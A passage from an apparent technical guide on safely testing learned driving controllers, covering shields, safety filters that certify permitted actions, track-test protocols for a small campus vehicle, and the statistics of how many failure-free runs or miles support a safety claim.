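Suppose the example vehicle is approaching a person and can travel at 0, 10 or 20 km/h. Time is divided into one-second steps and distance into 2.8 m cells, so the vehicle covers zero, one or two cells per step. During each step, the policy chooses whether the next step's speed will be 10 km/h lower, the same or 10 km/h higher, and the person either stays put or moves one cell closer. The gap between them must never reach zero while the vehicle is moving.

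In the first round of the solution, gaps of one or two cells are lost at 10 km/h because the gap can shrink by two cells in a step. At 20 km/h it can shrink by three, so gaps of up to three cells are lost.

The second round removes states where every action can lead to a lost state. At 20 km/h with a gap of four or five cells, the best choice is to slow down, but if the person steps forward, the vehicle will be travelling at 10 km/h with one or two cells left, which is already a lost state. A third round removes nothing more, so the remaining states are winning.

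| Gap in cells | Stopped | At 10 km/h | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Stay | Lost | Lost |
| 3 | Stay | Slow | Lost |
| 4 | Stay, speed up | Slow | Lost |
| 5 | Stay, speed up | Slow, hold | Lost |
| 6–7 | Stay, speed up | Slow, hold | Slow |
| 8 | Stay, speed up | Slow, hold, speed up | Slow |
| 9 or more | Stay, speed up | Slow, hold, speed up | Slow, hold |

The table is the shield. At 10 km/h and seven cells it blocks "speed up", even though a collision is at least two steps away.

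The coarse model makes the shield cautious. At 20 km/h, it requires a gap of six cells, or 16.7 m. The real vehicle stops from that speed in 4.2 m, while a person jogging towards it covers another 3.7 m. Smaller cells and shorter steps would allow a smaller gap but add many states. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their tool is still limited to small state spaces.

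### Shielding before or after the choice

A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. The policy then never proposes a forbidden action, but the training method must support such a list. Alternatively, the shield can let the policy choose freely and replace any forbidden action. This works with any policy, including one that is already trained.

When a shield replaces an action during training, the team has to decide what the policy should learn from the action it proposed but the vehicle never took. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the proposal or giving it the reward earned by the replacement. The second option doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, and penalties don't guarantee that the policy will stop making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training either way.

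In one simulation, a policy learned to drive a car around a block. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the underwater video game Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules without changing the policy's score. These results are encouraging, but the rules were simple and the shield read its inputs from the simulator's state.

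A badly chosen shield can make a task almost impossible. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for groups of agents. Trained policies did only slightly better than random movement under the stricter shield, but reached most of their targets with no collisions under the other.

### Accepting a small risk

The grid models the person as an opponent who always makes the worst move. If the team knows how likely each move is, it can use a probabilistic shield instead. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one.

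Suppose the person has a 10% chance of stepping forward at each time step. With the vehicle at 10 km/h and seven cells away, speeding up leads to a violation only if the person steps forward three times in a row, a risk of 0.1%. At six cells, the risk is 2.8%. A shield with a 1% risk threshold would permit speeding up at seven cells but not at six, whereas the worst-case shield blocks it at both distances.

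The threshold applies to each action, so the risk adds up over a run. A policy that took a separate 1% risk a hundred times would have a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses safety over whole runs and compares shields by the safety they achieve and the share of actions they still permit.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid world where an agent could slip into lava. Both shields kept violations rare on average over five training runs. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava, so judging it by reward alone would have overstated its safety.

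### Replacing the policy behind the filter

Neither the brake rule nor the grid uses the policy's weights, so in principle both remain valid after retraining, as does a verified backup controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is true.

They start with a common arrangement that fails. A checker tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If it rejects a proposal, the policy submits another. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the checker's errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one is then:

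1 − 0.95ᵏ

where k is the number of tries. This is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The policy doesn't have to be malicious, since many planners work by generating candidates until one passes. The increase does depend on how the errors are related. If the checker makes the same mistake on every candidate, retrying adds nothing and the figure stays at 5%. If its errors never overlap, it reaches 100% after 20 tries.

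The remedy is to certify the whole set of permitted actions at once. The error that matters is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action, and a policy can't increase that chance by making more proposals. The vehicle carries out a proposal only if it is in the set, and otherwise switches to a certified fallback. The policy must have no other way to control the motors and brakes. For example, a rule that skipped the check whenever the policy reported high confidence would remove the guarantee.

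Under these conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that for any policy:

probability of a violation during a run ≤ Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the filter treats as possible. Each ε is the chance of an error in computing the permitted set at one step, and η covers failures of the design itself, such as a fallback that does not work as proved. A fixed calculation that always enforces the rule makes every ε zero. If Γ were 0.2% and η 0.1%, the bound would then be 0.3% per run, even for a policy trained to cause crashes.

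The brake rule already has the right form, because one inequality describes every permitted acceleration. To allow for measurement error, the filter should permit only accelerations that are safe at every distance within the sensor's margin of error. If the sensor reads 20 m but could be wrong by 1 m, the filter has to use 19 m, and the required braking rises from 1.1 to 1.4 m/s².

Experiments support the idea that a filter can guarantee safety even when the policy is unsafe, but only if the filter ensures that a safe action will still exist at the next step. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested 30 unsafe policies, unchanged, with several filters. Only the filters that checked for a working backup manoeuvre prevented every collision, including on a map that was new to the policies. Filters that checked a condition only one step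 ahead still allowed collisions, even when they used the exact shapes of the vehicles.

*FAITH* (2026) froze a learned filter and trained a new policy behind it. The new policy was safe in 99.98% of cases in one environment and 100% in another. This is a weaker test of whether the policy can be replaced freely, because the new policy had learned to work with that filter.

As with a backup controller, the guarantee doesn't cover how well the vehicle does its job. If the policy outputs a command to drive straight through a parked van, the nearest safe command may be to stop in front of it indefinitely. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows simulated systems getting stuck at the edges of obstacles in this way. It reduces the problem by training the controller and the filter together, which makes it somewhat harder to replace one without the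 other.

In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a filter that only avoided danger kept a simulated racing car safe in 98.2% of 1,000 races, and the car averaged one overtake per race. With a filter that also accounted for the goal of the race, the car stayed safe in 98.0% of races and averaged 9.6 overtakes.

### When the sensors cannot settle the question

Certifying the whole set does not help if the filter cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose glare makes an empty road look exactly like a road with a person on it. A filter that permits "continue" 99% of the time when the road is empty will also permit it 99% of the time when a person is there.

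Wan and colleagues turn this into a general limit:

a + β + δ ≥ 1

Here a is the chance that the filter permits an action in the dangerous situation, and β is the chance that it refuses the same action when it is safe. The term δ measures how well the available observations separate the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.9 and the filter wrongly refuses the action 1% of the time, it must wrongly permit it at least 9% of the time.

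No filter using the same observations can avoid this limit. The team can add a distance sensor, which raises δ, or exclude low sun from the ODD. The filter can also choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as slowing enough to stop within the clearly visible distance.

### Wrong models and shared sensors

A filter's proof holds only if the vehicle and its surroundings behave as modelled. In the grid, a child who ran two cells in one second would break the model's assumptions. Alshiekh and colleagues deliberately count such an event as a win for the controller, since no shield can be expected to handle behaviour that its model excludes. This is mathematically reasonable, but it means the shield may stop protecting people just when something unexpected happens. The team should add a check that stops the vehicle whenever the gap shrinks faster than the model allows.

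If the brake filter is set for the wrong braking rate, the error may go unnoticed for a long time. With α at 0.5, the filter commands at most 2.2 m/s² when the vehicle approaches a visible obstacle from far away, so it would pass that test even on a wet road where the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s². But if a person stepped out 8 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h on that road, a filter set for 5 m/s² would calculate a positive margin, and the vehicle would hit the person at about 17 km/h. The track test therefore needs sudden obstacles as well as distant ones.

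Some researchers learn the model from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a cautious estimate of the model during training and compares the result with a shield built from the true model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that shields learned from recorded data help most when data are scarce. But in one of its benchmarks, policies trained on the smallest datasets could reach unsafe states despite the shield. On a real vehicle, such a shield is better treated as a way to improve training than as the final safeguard.

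A correct model can also receive bad inputs. Gao and colleagues note that a filter needs fresh estimates of the state and a fallback for when its calculation finds no answer. At 30 km/h, a 0.2 s old estimate places an obstacle 1.7 m too far away. Many published tests leave this problem out. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) takes the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator.

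*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that works from camera images. On a real wheeled robot, the filter took 9.2 ms per decision and reduced collisions for several navigation policies. Each combination of policy, filter setting and environment had only ten runs, and ten runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%. The policies also navigated by camera, so the filter and the policy could fail together.

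### When the filter opposes a human driver

A filter can also correct a person's commands. Oh and colleagues studied this with 83 people in a racing simulator. One group drove without a filter. A second had a last-resort filter, which did nothing until the car reached the edge of the safe set and then took over completely. The third had a smoother filter, based on a control barrier function, that stayed as close as possible to the driver's commands. Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety.

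How often a filter intervenes is a poor measure of how much it disturbs the driver. The smooth filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the driver's commands was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers who had the smooth filter also felt more in control and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter. The smooth filter led to significantly fewer failures than driving without a filter, but the two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

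The participants raced for a few minutes in a stationary simulator, so the results may not apply to a safety driver on a campus road. Oh and colleagues also warn that people may come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skills.

For a test vehicle, the harder problem is that the filter may wrongly override the driver. The brake rule only limits acceleration, so it never stops the driver from braking harder. But if the driver takes over to swerve around a person, a filter that considers only braking could slow the vehicle mid-swerve, when the driver needs the tyres' grip for steering. A filter responding to a falsely detected obstacle could also hold the vehicle on a level crossing while the driver is trying to clear it.

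The safety driver is there partly to catch the filter's errors, so a takeover should disconnect the filter as well as the policy. The bound that Wan and colleagues proved therefore applies only while the policy is driving. The team has to measure takeovers to support the driver's part of the safety argument, including some in which an instructor makes the filter brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

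## Testing on a small closed track

Early in a track campaign, the team runs takeover drills and tests the other safeguards before it scores the policy, because every later run relies on the safeguards to stop the vehicle if the policy fails. It starts with those that depend on the fewest other parts.

| Order | Test on the example vehicle | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press the emergency stop at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, fully loaded | No stop is longer than the monitor and filter assume |
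| 2 | Switch off the wireless transmitter at the far end of the road | Full braking begins within 0.5 s |
| 3 | Add a one-degree error to the steering | The vehicle stays in its lane |
| 4 | Freeze, delay or black out the camera image | The backup controller takes over within 0.5 s |
| 5 | Make the policy accelerate towards a foam figure | The vehicle stops at least 1 m short |
| 6 | Stage a failure that the safety driver does not expect | The driver brakes in time |

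The private road is long enough for the faster tests, since the vehicle needs only 17 m to reach 30 km/h at 2 m/s². The road's ordinary speed limit is 10 km/h, so these tests need their own written limits and conditions, including an empty road and a clear run-off area.

Injected faults should start small and at low speed. If a vehicle's axles are 1.7 m apart, an uncorrected one-degree steering error makes it drift 0.3 m at 10 km/h in the 2.72 s that an average driver took to respond in published research. At 30 km/h it drifts 2.6 m, because drift grows with the square of the speed.

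A frozen camera image tests a monitor harder than a black one. The frozen frame is a normal image, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar images may raise no alarm while the policy steers by an old view. To catch this, the monitor needs to check that successive images change while the wheels turn.

One safeguard can also mask faults in another. In the fifth test, the filter would normally slow the vehicle before it reached the threshold for switching to the backup, so the team has to turn the filter off to test the backup, while keeping the safety driver and emergency stop in place.

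### Surprising the safety driver

A drill has to measure whether the driver brakes, because drivers can watch the road and still crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand they needed to act.

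Trained safety drivers may do better, but a small team can't easily show it. If each driver had a 28% chance of crashing, all six drivers in a test would avoid crashing about one time in seven.

The hazard also has to come as a real surprise. *Do you trust me?* describes how experimenters staged a surprise on the Virginia Smart Roads test track. They told participants that the laps would let them experience the system's manoeuvres. A lead vehicle pulled over, and once the test vehicle was out of sight, its experimenter put a box on the road. On the example vehicle's road, an instructor could place the foam figure behind a parked van during a break.

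*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who face the same few failures repeatedly may become practised at handling them. Each driver's response to the first surprise failure is therefore the most useful measurement, and the team should report it separately from results of later drills. Drivers should agree to unannounced drills when they join the programme, and an instructor needs a second brake.

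### Testing the controller

The scenarios come from the ODD. For the campus road, they would include a person standing in the lane, a person stepping out from behind a parked car, a slow cyclist and a shaded bend. Each scenario has parameters that can be varied. Five values each for vehicle speed, distance to the person, walking speed and light give 625 combinations. With ten five-minute runs per combination, one scenario would take more than 500 hours.

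Runs are best concentrated where the outcome is likely to change. At 30 km/h, the policy has 0.8 s to start braking if the figure appears 15 m ahead, but less than 0.2 s at 10 m. At 8 m the vehicle cannot stop in time, so a fair criterion is how soon it brakes and how much speed it loses.

A small change in a parameter can make a controller fail. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Hamilton, Musau and colleagues trained controllers to steer a simulated one-tenth-scale car at a constant 1 m/s. One completed all 30 test runs at that speed without a collision, but crashed in all 30 runs at 1.5 m/s.

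Before the first run, the team should write down the pass criteria, the version of the weights, the number of repetitions and what would make a run invalid. Otherwise, they may be tempted to find reasons to discard failed runs. "No contact" is too weak as the only criterion, because a vehicle that stops 5 cm from the figure or never moves would pass. A better set might require the vehicle to stop at least 1 m short without help, then continue within ten seconds once the road is clear. Repetitions matter because image timing and light vary between runs.

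### Recording why each run ended

A count of stops mixes the policy's errors with everything else that can end a run, so the log needs separate categories for them. AVSC avoids the term "disengagement" because it mixes causes in the same way. California limits the term to technical failures and cases where safe operation requires a takeover, but people often use it whenever a human takes over, including at the planned end of a test.

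| Cause | Example | Does it count against the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy error | The filter braked while the policy was still accelerating | Yes, even if the vehicle stopped safely |
| Precautionary takeover | The driver braked 30 m from the figure | Undecided until the team replays the scene |
| False alarm | The monitor stopped the vehicle for a shadow | No, but it counts against the monitor |
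| Equipment or staff | The radio link dropped or the figure fell over | No, and the team repeats the run |
| Planned end | The vehicle reached the gate | No |

Suppose 200 runs include four policy errors and six precautionary takeovers where the team can't tell whether the policy would have failed. The policy's failure rate on those runs is then between 2% and 5%. Reporting only 2% would count all six uncertain runs as successes.

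### Waymo's track protocol

*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and three colleagues, who all worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, describes what happened when Waymo ran its driverless system through existing tests for driver-assistance features. They took the tests from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, and from draft procedures by the US regulator NHTSA, favouring those they expected to be difficult. The targets were mannequins and a dummy car that a vehicle can hit without damage.

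| Scenario | Test speeds (km/h) | Changes, apart from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | 10 to 60 | Extra vehicles to hide the child |
| Cyclist emerges from behind an obstruction | 32 to 60 | A taller obstruction |
| Cyclist crosses in full view, from either side | 60 | None |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 24 and 40 | Gap reduced to 6 m and 3 m in some runs |
| Car cuts in | 50 and 80 | None |
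| Car ahead brakes, pulls away and brakes again | 24 and 37 | None |
| Test vehicle turns across an oncoming car | 15 and 20 | None |
| Car ahead swerves to reveal a stopped car | 50 and 70 | A taller car ahead |

The system did not touch a target in any run. The results table lists a pass for every test but does not show how many times the team ran each one.

The changes were necessary because the original tests often failed to create an emergency. Waymo's sensors could detect the child before the parked cars hid it, and the cyclist over and under the obstruction. The vehicle slowed early, so the intended last-moment braking never happened. It also slowed for intersections and for parked cars that it may have misclassified as traffic. The team covered the track's signs and removed an intersection and a stop sign from the digital map to keep the vehicle at the test speed.

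The strongest argument against reusing driver-assistance tests is that they can specify the vehicle's path and speed, whereas a driverless system chooses both from the whole scene. If testers remove the parts of the scene that would make the vehicle drive cautiously, they can repeat the same emergency, but the vehicle might have avoided it on a real road. Schnelle and colleagues acknowledge that a special map could also make a test unrepresentative by accident or let someone tamper with the result.

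They also object on practical grounds that the dummy car's platform could not brake repeatably at more than about half the acceleration of gravity, and that none of the car-to-car tests had a high probability of severe injury even if the test vehicle did nothing. A software update can also make old results obsolete. They favour simulation and road testing, with thousands of scenario variations.

The objections are persuasive against using these tests as a general safety rating, but track tests are still useful because outsiders can watch them, while a company's own simulations are harder to check. For the example vehicle, the team could run each scenario twice, once with the normal scene to see whether the policy slows early, and once with a late reveal to see whether it can still stop.

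### What learned controllers have done on tracks

Published experiments with learned controllers usually cover much less. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a steering policy on a 2.2-tonne production car. With stability control switched off, the car approached a stationary obstacle at about 54 km/h on a straight, slippery course. It had to steer around the obstacle and return to its lane. The friction coefficient was about 0.3, so stopping by braking alone would have taken about 38 m.

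The researchers estimated the safe set from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers, then trained the policy in simulation. It avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in all ten simulated tests, which used different random seeds. On the real car, they compared it with a conventional planner that tracked its path by predictive control, which repeatedly uses a physical model to optimise the next few seconds. The learned policy steered at most 5 degrees, compared with 11 for the conventional planner, and roughly halved the car's peak sideways speed.

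The manoeuvre is impressive for a learned controller, but Jiang and colleagues report only one comparison case on the real car and do not give the number of runs. The policy also received the obstacle's position, so the experiment did not test whether the policy could find an obstacle in a camera image. Moving obstacles, other traffic and patches of different friction remain future work.

In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) ran more repetitions with a much smaller vehicle. They used the F1TENTH platform, named for one-tenth-scale racing, but their car was a modified one-eighth-scale model. The track was an L-shaped loop 17 m long and 1 m wide. They trained the policy in simulation on the same layout, and it then drove 20 laps on the real track. A predictive controller and an expert human driver also drove 20 laps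 each.

| Driver | Fastest lap within the boundaries | Average lap | Off-track score per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.56 s | 5.77 s | 0.0022 |
| Predictive control | 5.64 s | 5.80 s | 0.0008 |
| Human expert | 5.85 s | 5.94 s | 0.0197 |

The off-track score combines how far and how long the car left the track. The learned policy clearly beat the human, who had two hours of practice on an unusually slippery surface. The policy's average lead over predictive control was smaller than the variation between laps, and it strayed off the track more. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position, and there were no opponents. Another version of the policy did equally well in simulation but could not complete ten real laps without crashing.

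*Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports five test episodes without a crash, all in simulation. In each episode, a camera-based policy made 2,048 decisions as it drove a model vehicle around a simplified version of a Portuguese robotics competition track. When the researchers restored the track's pedestrian crossing and parking bays, training failed, apparently because the policy could not tell their painted lines from the lane markings. The researchers did not compare the policy with another controller, and they ran out of time to test it on the physical model.

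### What a scale model preserves

Scale models make early trials cheap, and a crash rarely hurts anyone. Engineers relate them to full-size vehicles through ratios without units. For steering, one such ratio is:

v√(m/(Cl))

Here v is speed, m is mass, C is the sideways stiffness of the front tyres and l is the distance between the axles. If this and several similar ratios match, the two vehicles follow paths of the same shape.

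In *Development of a Scaled Setup for Experimental Study*, Kumari and colleagues (2025) matched a 3.78 kg model to a 3,152 kg electric pickup in this way, although they had to assume typical tyre values. The model has to drive at 0.416 times the pickup's speed, and events take 0.248 times as long. Delays don't shrink with the vehicle, so a 0.2 s computing delay on the model corresponds to 0.8 s on the pickup.

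Braking doesn't scale in the same way. Their figures imply that the model would have to brake about 1.8 times as hard as the pickup to stop in the same number of vehicle lengths. If both have the same tyre friction, the model can't brake harder than the pickup in an emergency stop, so it takes 1.8 times as many vehicle lengths. This model was built to study energy use and had no brake pads. Measured and expected energy consumption differed by 8 to 25%.

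In *Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning*, Therrien, Lecompte and Girard (2023) tested how well such ratios help three small vehicles share braking data. By the researchers' measure, the ratios made predictions of the stopping position 480% more accurate in simulation without skidding, and 11% more accurate in hard braking with the real vehicles. The ratios represented the contact between tyre and ground with a single friction value, which probably explains part of the difference.

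*Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022) lists sensors, computers and chassis stiffness as differences that remain even when the ratios match. The consequences of a crash differ most, because at matched speeds the pickup has about 4,800 times the model's kinetic energy. A model is therefore useful for rehearsing steering software and fault injection, but the team has to measure stopping distances and takeovers on the full-size vehicle.

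### How a track can mislead

**Training and testing on the same loop** can hide large differences between controllers. Hamilton and colleagues tested four controllers in simulation on their training track, on the same track with traffic cones, and on two other tracks. The table shows the share of 30 simulated runs without a collision. It also shows crashes in ten runs with a real car on another track.

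| Training method | Training track | With cones | Walker track | Barca track | Real crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one track | 100% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 0 of 10 |
| Imitation, all three tracks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning (DDPG) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |

The perfect scores in the first column predicted almost nothing about the other columns. The controller trained on all three simulated tracks failed every real run, probably because it had overfitted to the simulator. SAC avoided head-on crashes but bumped the side of the real track nearly five times per run. Testers can check how a policy handles unfamiliar conditions by reserving a route that is not used in training and by changing the familiar one with cones or parked vehicles.

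**Memorised landmarks** are harder to spot, because a policy can drive well without using information about the road ahead. One of the racing policies received its position along the loop but no description of the track ahead. It averaged 5.81 s a lap, almost as fast as the policy that received a description of the upcoming bends. A camera policy might similarly learn to turn at a particular shed. To check for this, the team can cover or move landmarks and drive the road in the opposite direction.

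Cooperative targets move at a steady speed along a planned line. Schnelle and colleagues suggest using the vehicle's own plan to time a target's movement. This makes tests more repeatable, but it also makes the target's movement depend on the controller under test. The team should add runs in which the target starts at a random moment, hesitates or turns back.

Track tests are often designed for **fair weather**. The protocols that Waymo used require a smooth, flat surface with friction above 0.9, three times the value in the slippery-road experiment. The team should repeat key scenarios at dusk, in low sun and on a wet surface, or exclude those conditions from the ODD.

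Staff who know the test scenario in advance may slow down, watch more closely or stand where the controller predicts they will be. To prevent this, someone outside the test crew can draw the scenarios at random and tell only the people who operate the targets. Most runs should contain no staged hazard, so that the safety driver cannot assume one is coming.

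## What track results can support about the open road

A controller that fails fairly often can still complete a short series of track runs without a mistake. Suppose every run has the same chance p of passing, independently of the others, so the chance that n runs all pass is pⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any pass rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The lowest pass rate still possible is the one for which:

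pⁿ = 0.05

Five passes in five runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 0.55 on the pass rate, so the five crash-free episodes on the simulated Portuguese competition track do not rule out a policy that crashes 45% of the time. Showing a pass rate of at least p at the same confidence takes ln 0.05 / ln p consecutive passes, rounded up.

| Pass rate to show | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
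|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These figures hold only if the team counts every valid run. If the team restarts the count after each failure, a policy with a pass rate of exactly 95% will produce 59 clean runs in a row after about 390 runs on average.

For continuous driving, let λ be the number of failures per kilometre. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in D kilometres is e^(−λD). This equals 0.05 when λD is 3.0, which gives the rule of three:

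λ < 3/D at 95% confidence

If the illustrative vehicle drives 1,000 laps of its 250 m road without a failure, it covers 250 km in 25 hours. This result shows a failure rate below one per 83 km.

### The distance needed for a comparison with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, treating each mile as a run. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

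The table also applies the formula to their rates for injuries and crashes. The last column shows how long one vehicle would take to cover the distance if it drove nonstop on the private road at 10 km/h.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none | Time on the private road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,000 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 71 years |
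| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 29 years |

The death rate has changed little since. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles.

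A vehicle twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%. They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

Other evidence can shorten the distance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from the developer's confidence before road testing. Let θ be the probability that the vehicle already meets a strict target rate ε, and let p be the less demanding rate that the developer wants to show. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with θ, the failure-free distance needed is approximately:

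n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 is 0.95/0.05. A developer that is 90% sure that the vehicle is 100 times as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. A developer that is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

The result depends heavily on θ, which the developer has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems with similar verification later proved sound, and think a simple safety subsystem without machine learning could support a high value. A proof for the example vehicle's backup controller would help, but the team would probably struggle to find enough similar vehicles to justify a θ of 90%.

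### How a small track breaks the assumptions

All these bounds assume that the runs are independent, the vehicle does not change and the test conditions match those of real use.

Runs on the same afternoon share light, surface and staff. Suppose low sun makes the policy fail every run on one day in ten. If the team does all 59 runs on one day, the policy has a 90% chance of passing them all. If the team spreads them over 59 randomly chosen days, the chance falls to 0.2%. When conditions vary mainly between days, the number of days matters more than the number of runs.

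*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming tests are independent is sometimes cautious even when they are correlated, but that in some cases a failure-free record supports less confidence than one with a few failures. A plausible explanation is that a perfect record may mean the runs were nearly identical.

Retraining breaks the assumption that the vehicle stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test results support a reliability claim only if they all come from the same software version. If the team retrained the policy weekly and drove 100 laps with each of ten versions, the current version has only 25 km of evidence. That supports a bound of one failure per 8 km, not the one per 83 km that pooling all ten versions would give. An improving trend does not justify pooling them, because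 the latest update may have made the vehicle worse, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

Track conditions also differ from road conditions. Schnelle and colleagues note that the designers of consumer rating tests choose scenarios to separate good systems from bad ones, not to match the frequency and severity of real crashes. A driverless system may behave differently on a track if it has learned from road data where to expect parked cars and pedestrians.

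Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence carries over when a vehicle moves to a new city, and the same reasoning applies to a move from track to road. In their example, a developer with 90% prior confidence has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city. How much more it has to drive in the second depends on its confidence that the second is no more dangerous:

| Confidence that the new place is no more dangerous | Further failure-free miles needed |
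|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If confidence that the new place is no more dangerous than the first is 10% or less, the most pessimistic calculation gives no support to the claim about the new place. Even 80% confidence would be hard to defend when the first place is a closed road and the new one is a public road. Past a certain point, more failure-free driving in the first place raises the distance needed in the new one, because such a good record suggests that the first place is unusually easy.

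### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

A team can partly correct for an unrepresentative mix of tests by weighting each scenario by how often it occurs on the road, known as exposure weighting:

failures per km = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w is the number of times per kilometre that the vehicle meets a scenario, and f is the share of those encounters in which it fails. Suppose the example vehicle's team runs two scenarios 100 times each and counts how often each occurs on the campus road, both on ordinary days and at the start of term. The numbers are invented.

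| Scenario | Failures in 100 track runs | Encounters per 100 km, ordinary days | Failures per 100 km | Encounters per 100 km, start of term | Failures per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing in full view | 1 | 30 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Person stepping out from behind a parked car | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 11 of 200 | 32 | 0.5 | 38 | 1.1 |

The unweighted failure rate is 5.5%. Applying that rate to 32 encounters would give a prediction of 1.8 failures per 100 km, more than three times the weighted estimate for ordinary days. The weighted estimate doubles at the start of term, although the controller is the same.

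The team can also use the weights to decide where more runs would help most. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.7%, which would mean 1.4 failures per 100 km in the scenario with the person in full view. This easier scenario contributes more to the uncertainty than the harder one because it is so common, so the next runs would be more useful there.

Recordings of human driving can supply the weights. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* uses such recordings to estimate how often cars move between eight conditions, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling fast and whether it is braking. These frequencies may not fit a learned controller exactly. One that brakes abruptly, for example, will have more close calls with following cars than the recorded drivers did.

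A comparison with human drivers needs the same weighting. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between road types and is lowest on the state's turnpike. The safest roads for human drivers may not be the safest for an automated vehicle. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that California banned Waymo's vehicles from its freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

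A situation that the team never tested has no measured failure rate to weight, and leaving it out of the sum assumes that the vehicle always handles it. The rule of three can at least put an upper bound on how often such situations arise. If a person drives the campus road for 300 km and meets nothing outside the test list, untested situations occur less than once per 100 km at 95% confidence. But if the controller failed in all of them, they could still add nearly one failure per 100 km, twice the total for the two tested scenarios on ordinary days.

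### Supervised distance and replayed takeovers

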